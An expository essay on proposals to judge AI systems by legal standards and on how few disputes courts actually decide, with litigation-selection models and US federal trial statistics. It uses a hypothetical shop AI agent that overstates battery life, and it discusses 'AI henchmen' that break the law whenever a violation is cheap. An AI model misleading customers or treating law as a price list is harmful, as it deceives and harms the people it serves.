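# Rare court cases and the use of legal standards to judge AI

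## What a court judges, and why legal standards are proposed for AI

Law governs far more conduct than courts examine. A court takes up a matter only when someone brings it, and only about 0.4 percent of civil cases in United States federal courts reach trial. Over the past few years, legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed using law to judge how AI systems behave. They would apply both precise legal rules and open-ended tests, such as whether someone acted reasonably. These tests get much of their meaning from the disputes judges have decided. AI systems answer more questions and make more purchases than any court could review, so it is unclear whether tests that judges developed in a small number of disputes can work at that scale.

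### Rules, standards and precedent

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", settles the matter in advance, so a driver knows how to comply and an officer with a speed gun can check. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. Rules are easy to apply but work badly in unusual cases, since 50 km/h can be far too fast in fog. The standard covers the fog, but the driver must guess beforehand how a judge would later assess the driving.

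Reasonableness is the most familiar standard. In a negligence claim, where one person blames a loss on another's carelessness, the court compares the defendant with an imagined careful person in the same position. Sincerely trying his best is no defence for a clumsy defendant. The court may consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how much trouble a precaution would have been. The decision line is the point on the scale from careful to careless at which lawful conduct becomes unlawful, but the standard does not define that point numerically.

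A precedent is a past decision that guides or binds later ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes in deliberately simple terms how judges use precedent. A judge faces a new case, such as a claim by someone who slipped and fell. She identifies the legal issues, reads the statutes, looks for earlier decisions, and extends the pattern in them to the new facts. If the earlier decisions support two answers equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. She then gives her reasons, and her decision becomes a precedent for later judges.

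Even rules need precedents to clarify them. Caputo uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles. The word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether a child's scooter may enter, and people learn what the ban covers from examples. Judicial opinions provide such examples in detail. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a defamation case, the United States Supreme Court set out the rule for private figures and explained which facts made Gertz one. A later judge can compare the next plaintiff with him. Standards depend on precedent even more than rules do because their wording settles so little, so a shortage of decisions is a bigger problem for them.

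### From a sales claim to a judgment

Suppose an online camping gear shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. A customer asks whether a $180 battery pack will run a small fridge overnight. The agent says it will run one for ten hours, but the pack lasts only four.

Under American contract law, a buyer may undo a contract if a fraudulent or a material misrepresentation induced her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article on legal duties for AI agents, cites the standard summary of this test. "Material" and "justified" are both standards. Fraud would raise the question of what the seller knew or intended, which is awkward when software wrote the sentence. But a material misrepresentation is enough, so a court could let the buyer out of the sale without deciding what an AI agent can intend. The buyer's claim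 would be against the shop, because an AI system cannot currently owe its own legal duties.

The agent's reply must pass through ten filters before a court publishes a view of it. First, someone must suffer a loss that the law recognises. Many customers who read the reply buy nothing, and some buy the pack to charge phones, which it does well. A buyer who does plug in a fridge must then notice that the pack fell short, and she may put a warm fridge at dawn down to a hot night or a bad cable. Next she must blame the shop. She may instead blame the manufacturer, or herself for not charging the pack fully, and the chat window showing the promise of ten hours closed weeks ago. She must then ask the shop for something, and plenty of people write off 180 dollars. If she does complain, the shop may refund her, and then no court rules on the reply.

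A buyer whom the shop turns away needs a lawyer, or thinks she does, and the lawyer's first hour may cost more than the battery. Small-claims courts let people appear without a lawyer, but they seldom publish the reasons for their decisions. A lawyer might instead bring a class action, a single suit on behalf of hundreds of buyers with similar claims, if enough of them kept a record of the chat. The time limit for filing may also have run out, or the shop's terms of sale may send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose rulings set no precedent for the courts.

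Once she files, the shop will often want to settle, which means agreeing to end the dispute without a court's decision on who was right. Typically the shop pays something, admits nothing and asks her not to discuss it. The law still influences the settlement, because each side considers what a court would probably do when it bargains. Scholars call this influence the shadow of the law. But the settlement leaves no public answer to whether it was unlawful to promise ten hours for a four-hour battery.

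If the two sides cannot agree, the shop's lawyers will file motions, which ask the judge to end the case before trial. The judge may dismiss the suit because the buyer's account, even if true, describes no legal wrong, or may rule for one side because the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. Such a ruling can be an adjudication, a decision on whether particular conduct met the law. The trial rate, the share of filed cases that reach trial, therefore understates how much courts decide, and not all the other cases settle.

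A case that is not resolved by motions or bargaining goes to trial, where a jury may hear it, and juries usually do not explain their verdicts. Outsiders learn where the court drew the line only if a judge writes an opinion and someone publishes it. Even then, a trial court's opinion may persuade other courts but usually does not bind them. Binding precedent comes mostly from appeals, and few people in a dispute over a battery pack would pay for one.

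The ten filters together can remove most incidents even if no single filter is severe. If each passed half of the incidents that reached it, one in 1,024 would remain. The one-half figure is illustrative, and the real proportions differ from one kind of dispute to another. Whether an incident passes the filters also depends on factors other than how badly the reply misled someone, such as the price of the goods or whether the buyer took a screenshot.

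### The proposal to use law as a yardstick

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Developers do much of it by writing down how a system should behave and training the system to match. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer research that uses law instead of, or in addition to, this approach. The paper defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods.

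Their main reason is legitimacy. When a company writes the specification, a private body chooses the values, often out of public view. In a democracy, legislators and courts make law through procedures that citizens can take part in and contest, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues add that law has long-established methods for resolving conflicts between values, and that the target for a system aligned to law changes as legislators amend the law, though engineers would still have to keep the system's legal sources current. They also argue that law is more detailed. A developer's guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" may include only a few short scenarios, whereas judge-made law contains a vast number of decided cases.

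The survey describes three uses of law, and each could apply to the battery shop's agent. The agent could follow the content of the law on misrepresentation, which the survey would recommend whether or not that law formally applies to AI systems. It could use legal methods of interpretation, reading an instruction to "be enthusiastic about our products" by its likely purpose and not as permission to invent claims about battery life. Or its designers could copy a legal structure such as agency law, under which an agent stays within the authority its principal granted and sometimes has to ask before acting.

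Caputo takes the comparison of methods furthest, treating AI models as close analogues of judges. Training data is like precedent, the user's prompt is like a new case, and the output is like a holding. When several outputs fit the data, principles instilled by the developer decide between them, much as justice or policy does for a judge. He recommends that researchers develop rules together with illustrative examples, and have people respond to both, because neither is enough alone. The analogy is weakest on who reads the decision, the point that matters most here. A judge's opinion goes to the parties, possibly to an appeal court, and into the body of opinions that later judges read, while the agent's reply about the battery goes to one customer.

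O'Keefe and colleagues make a narrower and firmer proposal. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They also want it to require designers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, even on the orders of the people they serve. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that benefits the people they serve. It likens the henchman to the "bad man" of Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the American judge who wrote in 1897 that someone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man does, caring only about the material consequences.

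This contrast matters because so few incidents pass through the filters and end in a judgment. Suppose that overstating the battery wins an extra sale worth 30 dollars to the shop, and that one incident in 1,024 ends in a judgment. If judgments were the only cost, a henchman would have no reason to be accurate unless each one cost the shop more than about 30,700 dollars. Refunds and lost reputation would lower that figure, but an agent that treats the law as a price list will still find many violations cheap. The article's alternative is what Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person accepts a legal rule as a guide to conduct and not merely as a forecast of penalties. Whether an AI system can hold such an attitude is contested. O'Keefe and colleagues need only the weaker claim that designers can make a system behave as if it did.

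They draw here on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of regulating through design. The classic example is a speed bump, which slows cars with no officer present. If agents reliably followed the law, the state could spend less on policing them and would have less reason to search through their users' affairs. They are unsure which laws an agent should follow, and think an agent should perhaps take some legal risks. They consider the case for law-following agents strongest where agents exercise government power, and a camping shop is far from that setting. They also leave open how courts would handle legal tests that refer to a state of mind, and suggest that in some contexts negligence may be harder to establish for an AI agent than intent. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to use reasonableness as a standard, since the imagined careful person has human eyesight, memory and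 time.

The field is young, and its main texts have overlapping contributors. Caputo is a lead author of the survey, and O'Keefe is a core contributor to it. Interest extends beyond this group. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) report on a meeting of more than forty scholars from law, computer science and neighbouring disciplines, and note that participants may disagree with many of the ideas recorded.

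One argument for judging AI by legal standards depends on court cases. Kolt and colleagues hold that real disputes test legal rules in court, and that resolving them lets the law become "more complete over time as precedent accumulates". This is a plausible description of how judge-made law grows, but they support it with works of legal theory and do not measure how much of the law such disputes have filled in, or how fast. Only disputes that end in a reasoned, public decision add to the law in this way. If disputes over battery claims all ended in refunds or confidential settlements, they would leave the law of misrepresentation no more complete than before.

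The same survey treats legal alignment as necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, even if the law were complete, because law does not address many moral questions and holds only a small part of what a community values. The shop's agent might describe every battery accurately and still steer an anxious customer towards a model twice the size she needs without breaking the law. The survey also recognises that strict obedience to the law can be unjust or harmful, and that the law itself excuses some violations.

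### The objection from rare cases

If legal standards get their detail from decided cases, and hardly any conduct becomes a decided case, then the standards may offer no specific guidance on most of what AI systems do. This objection to judging AI by legal standards combines three questions that call for different evidence.

- How few cases do courts judge? Court records and surveys can answer this, at least roughly, and the answer limits how many points along the decision line precedent can fix.
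- Which cases do they judge? A small random sample of disputes could reveal a lot about the rest. A selection effect, meaning a systematic difference between the disputes that courts judge and those they do not, could make even a large collection misleading.
- Does the standard still guide the conduct that nobody judges? That depends on what shopkeepers, drivers and doctors do when no lawsuit is in prospect, and court files cannot show it.

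The rarity of court cases does not by itself defeat the proposal, because a legal standard applies to conduct when it happens, whether or not a court ever hears of it. If the reply about the battery was a material misrepresentation, it was one even for the customer who did nothing about it. Lawyers often apply the law to matters that no judge will decide. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the US executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, and government lawyers still analyse them.

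It is harder for a person or an AI system to find out what the standard requires in a case no court has judged. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent reason from the legal materials on its own, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide. Judges already do something similar. When a federal court must apply state law and the state's decisions are inconclusive, it estimates how the state's highest court would rule. The agent would need limits on what it may consider, so that it could not expect a favourable ruling because evidence was hidden or a judge was bribed. It would also have little to predict in cases where no court is ever likely to rule.

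Predictions based on past cases also reflect the ways those cases are unusual. An agent that learned the law of sales talk from published opinions would mainly learn about disputes that somebody thought were worth the cost of going to court, and these would seldom include a dispute like the one over the 180-dollar battery.

The rarity of court cases has another consequence, which would remain even if every prediction were right. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawmakers wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement, and without billions of AI agents in mind. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even with a passenger in a medical emergency, would obey the law more strictly than the public or lawmakers perhaps ever wanted. The effect is less clear for a standard, since "reasonable" can allow for the emergency. But someone still has to decide how much it allows, and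 the filters that make court cases rare keep most of those decisions from reaching a judge.

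## Models of which disputes go to trial

Since the early 1970s, scholars have built mathematical models of which disputes settle and which go to trial. Priest and Klein (1984) proposed the best-known model in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They concluded that disputes at trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes, because close cases go to trial while most strong claims and most hopeless ones settle. A rival family of models, in which one side knows more than the other, implies that the cases at trial are the ones the better-informed side expects to win. The choice between these models affects what people can learn from judgments about where a legal standard draws its line.

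### A scale of conduct and two estimates

Priest and Klein's model places every dispute on a scale according to how the defendant's conduct compares with what the law requires. In a negligence dispute, the less care the defendant took, the further right the dispute lies. The decision line is a single point on this scale. A court finds for the plaintiff if the dispute lies on the line or to the right of it, and otherwise for the defendant. Courts make no mistakes in the model, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is either 0 or 100 percent.

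Both sides know where the line is but are unsure where their own dispute lies. Each side's estimate equals the true position plus an error. The two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and the same standard deviation, σ, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within one σ of the truth.

Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong, so it centres a bell curve on that estimate. It takes the share of the area under the curve to the right of the line as the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. A side whose estimate falls exactly on the line puts that chance at 50 percent. The plaintiff's figure for this chance is p and the defendant's is d, so a confident defendant has a low d.

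### The condition for a trial

Let J be the damages that the defendant pays if he loses, C the two sides' trial costs added together, and S their costs of settling added together. The plaintiff expects pJ from a trial, less her own trial costs. The lowest settlement she will accept is that sum plus her own cost of settling. The defendant expects a trial to cost him dJ plus his own trial costs, and the most he will pay is that sum minus his cost of settling. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no settlement suits both and the case goes to trial. Collecting the probabilities on one side and the costs on the other gives the condition for a trial:

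p − d > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side is the amount the parties would jointly save by settling, as a share of the damages. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out this condition in the early 1970s. Priest and Klein added the scale of conduct, from which they derived p and d.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee 2025), a review of the model and its critics, uses two pairs of estimates to show why position on the scale matters. To express them in dollars, suppose damages (J) are $100,000, a trial would cost each side $12,000, and settling would cost each side $2,000. The combined cost of trial (C) is then $24,000, the combined cost of settling (S) is $4,000, and (C − S)/J is 0.2.

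In the first pair, the plaintiff's estimate lies on the line and the defendant's lies one σ to the left. The plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 50 percent and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. The gap of 34 points exceeds 20, so the case goes to trial. She will accept no less than 40 to settle, and he will pay no more than 26.

In the second pair, the plaintiff's estimate lies two σ to the left of the line and the defendant's lies three. They disagree about the conduct as much as before, but p is now about 2 percent and d about 0.1 percent. The gap is only about 2 points, so the case settles. Cases far to the right of the line also settle, for close to the full damages, because both sides are nearly sure that the plaintiff would win.

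The second pair also shows a weakness in the model. A plaintiff who expects to win about 2 at a trial that would cost her 12 has no good reason to go to trial, but the model lets her bargain as if she would. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) dropped this assumption and modelled the bargaining explicitly. In most of the outcomes it analysed, close cases still went to trial and extreme ones settled.

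They illustrate this with a car accident on a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour, where each side's estimate of the speed is usually within 5 miles per hour of the truth. If the car was doing 50, the driver may think 45 and the injured person 55, so both know the driver was speeding. If it was doing 30, the driver may think 25 and the injured person 35, so each expects to win. The camping shop's promise of ten hours from a battery pack that lasts four resembles the car doing 50. Once both sides have tested the battery, they have little to dispute except the settlement amount. A dispute over a promise of four and a half hours would be more likely to reach a judge if someone sued, but the shortfall may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

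### Where the fifty percent comes from

Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials, whatever the legal standard. They supported the prediction with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016) provided formal proofs more than thirty years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*.

In the proof, z is a dispute's distance from the line in units of σ, counted as positive on the plaintiff's side. The chance that a dispute goes to trial depends only on z, and it is the same at z and −z because the bell curve is symmetric. For example, if the plaintiff's estimate lies two σ to the right of the line and the defendant's lies on it, she puts her chance of winning at 98 percent and he puts it at 50. If her estimate lies on the line and his lies two σ to the left, the figures are 50 and 2 percent, so the gap is 48 points in both cases. Conduct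 that fell just inside the law is therefore as likely to reach trial as conduct that fell outside it by the same distance.

The win rate also depends on how disputes are distributed along the scale. If twice as many disputes lie just to the left of the line as just to the right, defendants will win about two-thirds of the trials. The imbalance shrinks as estimates improve, because when σ is small, only disputes in a thin band around the line go to trial. Any smooth distribution is nearly flat across a thin enough band, so almost equal numbers fall on each side and the win rate is close to 50 percent.

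The number of trials at distance z is proportional to T(z) × g(L + σz), where T is the chance of a trial, g is the density of disputes and L is the position of the line. As σ shrinks towards zero, g(L + σz) approaches g(L) for every z. Dividing the plaintiffs' wins by all trials cancels this constant, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches the area under the right half of a symmetric curve divided by the area under the whole curve, which is one half. The cancellation is valid only if the area under T is finite, which Lee and Klerman proved separately.

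If σ were exactly zero, both sides would know the result and nobody would go to trial. Fifty percent is therefore the limit of the win rate as trials disappear.

### When only one side knows the facts

Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equally good information, but a surgeon usually knows more than the patient about what happened in the operation. In the 1980s Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk developed screening models. In these models, one side knows the plaintiff's chance of winning. The other side knows only how those chances are distributed across disputes, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it settlement proposal.

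Suppose damages are 100, a trial costs each side 10, and settling costs nothing. Half of the defendants have weak cases and would lose at trial with probability 0.8. The other half have strong cases and would lose with probability 0.2. Each defendant knows which kind of case he has, but the plaintiff knows only the proportions.

A weak defendant expects a trial to cost him 80 in damages and 10 in legal costs, so he will pay up to 90 to avoid one. A strong defendant will pay up to 30. The plaintiff needs to consider only three demands: 30, which both would accept; 90, which only the weak defendant would accept; and anything above 90, which both would refuse. A demand between 30 and 90 would get the same response as 90 but bring in less money.

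| Plaintiff's demand | Weak defendant | Strong defendant | Plaintiff's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | settles | settles | 30 |
| 90 | settles | goes to trial | 50 |
| More than 90 | goes to trial | goes to trial | 40 |

If the plaintiff demands 90, she receives it in half of the disputes. In the other half she faces a strong defendant at trial, where she has a 20 percent chance of winning 100 and spends 10 on costs, so she expects to gain 10. Her average is 50, so she demands 90 and only the strong defendants go to trial. Plaintiffs then win 20 percent of trials. If every dispute had gone to trial, they would have won half of them, including 80 percent of those that settled.

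The defendants with the worst cases pay, and only those with a good answer go to court, regardless of how close any case is to a decision line. If more than three quarters of the defendants were strong, the plaintiff would do better to demand 30, and no dispute would reach court.

The same figures give the opposite win rate if it is the plaintiffs who know the facts. Suppose half of them would win with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the defendant makes the final offer. Weak plaintiffs will accept 10, but strong ones will accept no less than 70. Offering 10 costs the defendant 50 on average, since he pays 10 to each weak plaintiff and expects to lose 90 at trial against each strong one. Offering 70 would settle every dispute but cost him 70 each time. So he offers 10, only the strong plaintiffs go to trial, and they win 80 percent of the time. The law and the costs have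 not changed, and plaintiffs would still win half of all disputes if every one were tried.

In another group of models, called signalling models, the informed side proposes a settlement and the other side treats the proposal as a clue to the facts. Trial becomes steadily more likely as the informed side's case gets stronger, with no sharp cutoff between cases that settle and cases that go to trial.

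Klerman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one side is fully informed and the other knows nothing about the particular case. In a discrimination suit, the dismissed worker may know better how her supervisor treated her, and the employer may know better how her work compared with that of others, but each can find out much of what the other knows. When they modelled both sides as having overlapping information and let one side make a final offer, close cases still went to trial, but the side that made the offer won more often. That side settles nearly all the cases it would probably lose and goes to trial in those where it is somewhat ahead. So if plaintiffs win 70 percent of trials, the evidence may have favoured them only slightly in many of those cases.

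### Any win rate is possible

*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996) uses a model in which only one side knows the facts to show that plaintiffs can win any share of trials, and that they could have won any other share of the cases that settled. If the example is changed so that weak defendants would lose with probability 0.9 and strong ones with probability 0.5, the plaintiff demands 100, the strong defendants go to trial, and plaintiffs win exactly half of the trials. Plaintiffs would have won 70 percent of all disputes, and the parties' estimates are far too inaccurate to produce a 50 percent rate in the way Priest and Klein described, but an observer might still think the result confirmed their prediction.

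The two families of models have more in common than this suggests. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, describes a model by how the two sides' beliefs vary across disputes, which pairs of beliefs lead to trial, and how often the plaintiff would actually win given each pair. He proves that any model of this form is equivalent to a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model in which costs and stakes may vary from case to case.

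In the example with the demand of 90, the plaintiff cannot tell weak defendants from strong ones, so she estimates her chance of winning at the average, 50 percent. Strong defendants estimate it at 20 percent and weak ones at 80. Trial costs add up to 20 and settling is free, so (C − S)/J is 0.2, or 20 points. The plaintiff's estimate is 30 points above the strong defendant's, which is enough for a trial. It is 30 points below the weak defendant's, so that dispute settles. Priest and Klein's condition therefore gives the same outcomes as the demand of 90. The two models differ in how beliefs relate to the facts, but the condition for a trial can be the same in both.

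Gelbach also shows that Shavell's result does not depend on one side knowing more. Suppose that in nearly every dispute both sides are certain of the outcome and agree on it, so they settle. In a few disputes the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 90 percent and the defendant puts it at 10 percent, and these go to trial. In an equally small number the beliefs are reversed, so both sides are pessimistic and they settle. Each side is as well informed as the other, and the rate at which plaintiffs win depends on which side tends to be right when both are optimistic. If the true chance lies three quarters of the way towards the defendant's figure, plaintiffs win 30 percent of trials, however rare such disagreements become. Priest and Klein arrive at 50 percent because the errors in their model are balanced, so neither side is right more often in the disputes that go to trial.

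Priest and Klein's assumption that people settle whenever a settlement would suit both is also questionable, because haggling can make a good deal collapse. Gelbach restates a 2007 model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman in which each side submits a sealed offer, and the case settles at the midpoint if the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff asks. Suppose a trial would cost each side 20 percent of the damages and settling would cost nothing, so that settling would save the two sides 40 percent in total. Under Priest and Klein's condition, the case would go to trial only if the gap between p and d exceeded 40 points. In the sealed-offer model, a gap of more than 20 points is enough, because each side bids less generously than it could in the hope of a better price.

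### Unequal stakes and repeat players

The examples so far assume that when the plaintiff wins, the defendant loses exactly what the plaintiff gains. Lee and Klerman give product liability as a case where the defendant loses more, because a judgment can damage a manufacturer's reputation and help other claimants.

Suppose that settling saves 20, as in the first set of costs, and that the defendant would lose 200 when the plaintiff gains 100. The two disputes with a gap of 48 points would both go to trial if the stakes were equal. In the dispute where the estimates are 98 and 50 percent, the plaintiff now expects to win 98 and the defendant expects to lose 100, so they settle. In the dispute where the estimates are 50 and 2 percent, the plaintiff expects to win 50 and the defendant expects to lose only about 4, so they go to trial. The defendant's higher stakes therefore lead to a settlement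 in the dispute where he was probably in the wrong, but not in the one where he was probably in the right. Lee and Klerman prove the general result that, as both sides' estimates become accurate, the side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials.

Sometimes the plaintiff has more at stake than the defendant. A court that declares a patent invalid also ends the holder's claims against every other infringer, so the holder stands to lose more than the damages in one suit. If the difference is large enough, a case goes to trial even when both sides know who will win. For example, if a trial costs each side 12 and a settlement costs each side 2, a holder who is sure to win and values victory at 150 will accept no less than 140, while an infringer who would lose 100 will pay no more than 110. Such a case is easy to decide because it is far from the decision line, so the judgment would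 add little to what people know about where the line lies.

Companies that repeatedly face the same kind of claim have reason to consider how a ruling in one case will affect later ones. The legal sociologist Marc Galanter called them "repeat players" in 1974, in contrast to "one-shotters", who seldom go to court. The camping shop is a repeat player if its AI agent has told a thousand buyers that the battery runs a fridge for ten hours. One buyer has 180 dollars at stake, but the shop has 180,000 if a ruling in her favour would lead the others to claim too. The shop will refund her if it expects to lose and fight if it expects to win, so most judgments will come from disputes in which it had a good defence.

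The party with better information often also has more at stake, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Doctors usually know more than their patients about what went wrong, and they also have a reputation to protect. Either fact could explain why patients lose most malpractice trials.

### How Priest and Klein's hypotheses stand

Klerman and Lee separate five hypotheses that readers have drawn from the 1984 article, and judge each against later theory and evidence.

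| Hypothesis | Claim | Theory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes at trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved under Priest and Klein's assumptions; holds in nearly all other models | Strong |
| Fifty-percent limit | The plaintiff win rate approaches 50 percent as both sides' predictions become accurate | Proved for equal stakes; models with one fully informed side show no tendency towards 50 percent | Weak and partly negative |
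| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True only under some conditions | Weak and partly negative |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved as predictions become accurate; apparently unexamined where one side knows more | Weak and partly negative |
| No inferences | Win rates reveal nothing about the legal standard or the people who apply it | False under many plausible assumptions | Scarce but good, and against it |

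Priest and Klein thought real courts were close enough to the fifty-percent limit for it to matter in practice. About one percent of American cases reached trial, so they inferred that 99 percent settled and that the two sides almost always agreed on the likely result. But judges end many cases on motions, which means far fewer than 99 percent settle and the parties' predictions must be worse than Priest and Klein supposed. Priest and Klein also put (C − S)/J at one third, because American lawyers often take a third of the award as their fee. Klerman and Lee reply that a client on such terms pays a third whether she settles or wins at trial, so the fee does not measure what settling saves. It also leaves out the defendant's costs.

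The fifty-percent bias is a weaker claim about ordinary conditions, where predictions are imperfect. Lee and Klerman could prove it in general only for disputes spread along the scale in a symmetric and "log-concave" way, which means that the logarithm of the distribution curve never bends upwards. A bell curve meets both conditions, and they show that neither condition is enough on its own. Nobody knows whether real disputes are spread like this, because the ones that settle leave few records.

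The last hypothesis has caused the most practical argument. If win rates carried no information about the law, researchers could not use them to tell whether a new ruling had made a standard stricter. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) argued that selection is only partial, so win rates are informative. They argued that, under a wide range of assumptions, plaintiffs win a larger share of trials when the law moves far enough in their favour, and that the difference would be detectable in samples of reasonable size. Gelbach thinks this is "unduly optimistic", because the conditions under which it holds are hard to tell apart from those under which it fails.

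The example with weak and strong defendants supports his point. Suppose that a new ruling raises both kinds of defendant's chance of losing by 10 percentage points, to 0.9 and 0.3. Plaintiffs would now win 60 percent of all disputes instead of 50, and their win rate at trial would rise from 20 to 30 percent. Suppose instead that the two chances stay at 0.8 and 0.2, but the ruling turns some strong defendants into weak ones, so that only a third are strong. Plaintiffs would again win 60 percent of all disputes, but they would still win only 20 percent of trials. A researcher looking at the trial win rate would conclude that nothing had changed. Lee and Klerman note that a change in the law that helps plaintiffs may even lower their win rate at trial, if both sides make accurate estimates and know how disputes are spread along the scale.

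### Reading fifty judgments

Suppose that, over some years, courts decide fifty disputes about what shops or their AI agents said about a battery, and the shops win forty. If those fifty were a fair sample of all such disputes, most such claims about batteries would be lawful. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) finds that settlements and court awards in New York had very similar averages and distributions, and presents a model in which the disputes that courts decide are a fair sample. But it also shows that the same data fit generalised versions of the models in which the decided disputes are not a fair sample.

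If the shops know the facts better than the buyers do, the forty wins are weak evidence about shops in general. The buyers with the strongest cases would have got their money back, and the courts would have seen only those whom a confident shop had refused. Misleading sales claims might be common and still almost never appear in a judgment. An AI developer who trained an agent on these opinions would show it many examples of acceptable sales talk and few of flagrantly misleading sales talk.

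On Priest and Klein's account, the fifty disputes lie near the line between legal and illegal exaggeration, some on each side. Forty wins for the shops could then mean that the shops had more at stake than the buyers and settled whenever they expected to lose, or only that more disputes lie just inside the law than just outside it. The judgments would be good evidence of how far a seller may exaggerate, but poor evidence of how often sellers exceed that limit.

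The score of forty to ten fits all of these explanations, but they call for different uses of the fifty opinions. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, improved on the win rate alone by estimating the decision line, the parties' uncertainty and the inequality of stakes together, from both trial rates and win rates. Their version of Priest and Klein's model fitted four of the six types of case studied. A more direct test is to examine the disputes that settled and judge who would have won them, but courts rarely hold the records this requires.

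## Court records, surveys and case files: how few disputes are judged and how they differ

Federal district courts in the United States ended 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4 percent) reached trial. In the year to June 1990, they ended 213,429 civil cases, and 9,263 (4.3 percent) reached trial. The counts come from the U.S. Courts table *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, which leaves out cases in which the government takes land.

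| Year | Cases ended | Trials | Trial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3.2% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 309,361 | 3,309 | 1.1% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 270,902 | 1,365 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

### The earplug cases in the 2025 count

Trials fell by 82 percent between 1990 and 2025, while the number of cases ended rose by 91 percent. Most of that rise came after 2020, and much of it came from a single dispute, in which plaintiffs in more than 390,000 cases claimed that 3M's combat earplugs had caused hearing loss and tinnitus in service members. When many federal suits raise the same questions of fact, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for the stages before trial, which is called multidistrict litigation. The earplug suits went to a judge in the Northern District of Florida.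 3M lost several test cases and agreed to pay $6 billion. In September 2025 the judge said that no cases remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025).

Northern Florida ended 149,260 civil cases in 2025, more than a third of the national total, and 141,214 the year before, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*. Excluding that district's cases while keeping all 1,681 trials raises the 2025 trial rate from 0.4 percent to about 0.65 percent. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* counts 163,817 cases that ended that year in combined dockets across the country, and excluding those instead gives a rate of about 0.69 percent.

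The closing of mass dockets therefore inflated the 2025 total, and the trial rate for other federal cases is closer to 0.7 percent than 0.4. That is still well below the 2015 rate of 1.1 percent, which would also be higher without the mass dockets.

The corrected rate, which leaves out the earplug cases, is a better guide to the chance of a trial in an ordinary lawsuit. The uncorrected rate, which includes them, matters for conduct that repeats on a large scale, because mass dockets hold many claims about one product and produce very few trials. Since 1968 the panel has brought 1,309,868 suits into such dockets and sent 17,678 back for trial, or 1.3 percent. An AI agent that gave thousands of customers the same wrong answer would lead to claims of this sort, if the customers sued at all.

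Trial rates also vary with the subject of the dispute. In 2025, 6.2 percent of patent cases about generic drugs and 3.6 percent of road-injury cases in which the federal government was a party reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. For suits under federal consumer credit law, which are closer to an ordinary dispute with a shop, the figure was 0.2 percent, or 19 trials in 8,410 cases. A residual group of civil rights suits had the most trials of any category, at 249. The fields where trials accumulate fastest are not the ones that cover the most everyday conduct.

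The same table has a column for cases that ended with "court action", which evidently includes settled cases closed by a court order, so it is not a count of decisions. The category that appears to contain the earplug suits had 162,125 endings, of which 157,697 fall under court action, even though a settlement disposed of the docket. Only 115 cases in that category reached trial.

### Settlements, motions and defaults

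Some cases that never reach trial end without a settlement. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. So out of 1,000 ordinary federal cases, roughly 670 settle and about 7 reach trial. The other 320 or so often end on a motion and sometimes because the plaintiff gives up. It is uncertain how many of them produce a ruling on whether anyone's conduct was lawful, but the number is probably much larger than 7.

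State courts handle the great majority of American cases, and their records are less uniform. *Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015) used data on more than 900,000 cases from every court with civil jurisdiction in ten urban counties, about 5 percent of the national caseload. Contract cases made up 64 percent, and the largest group of these was debt collection. Half of the judgments in contract cases were for $2,272 or less.

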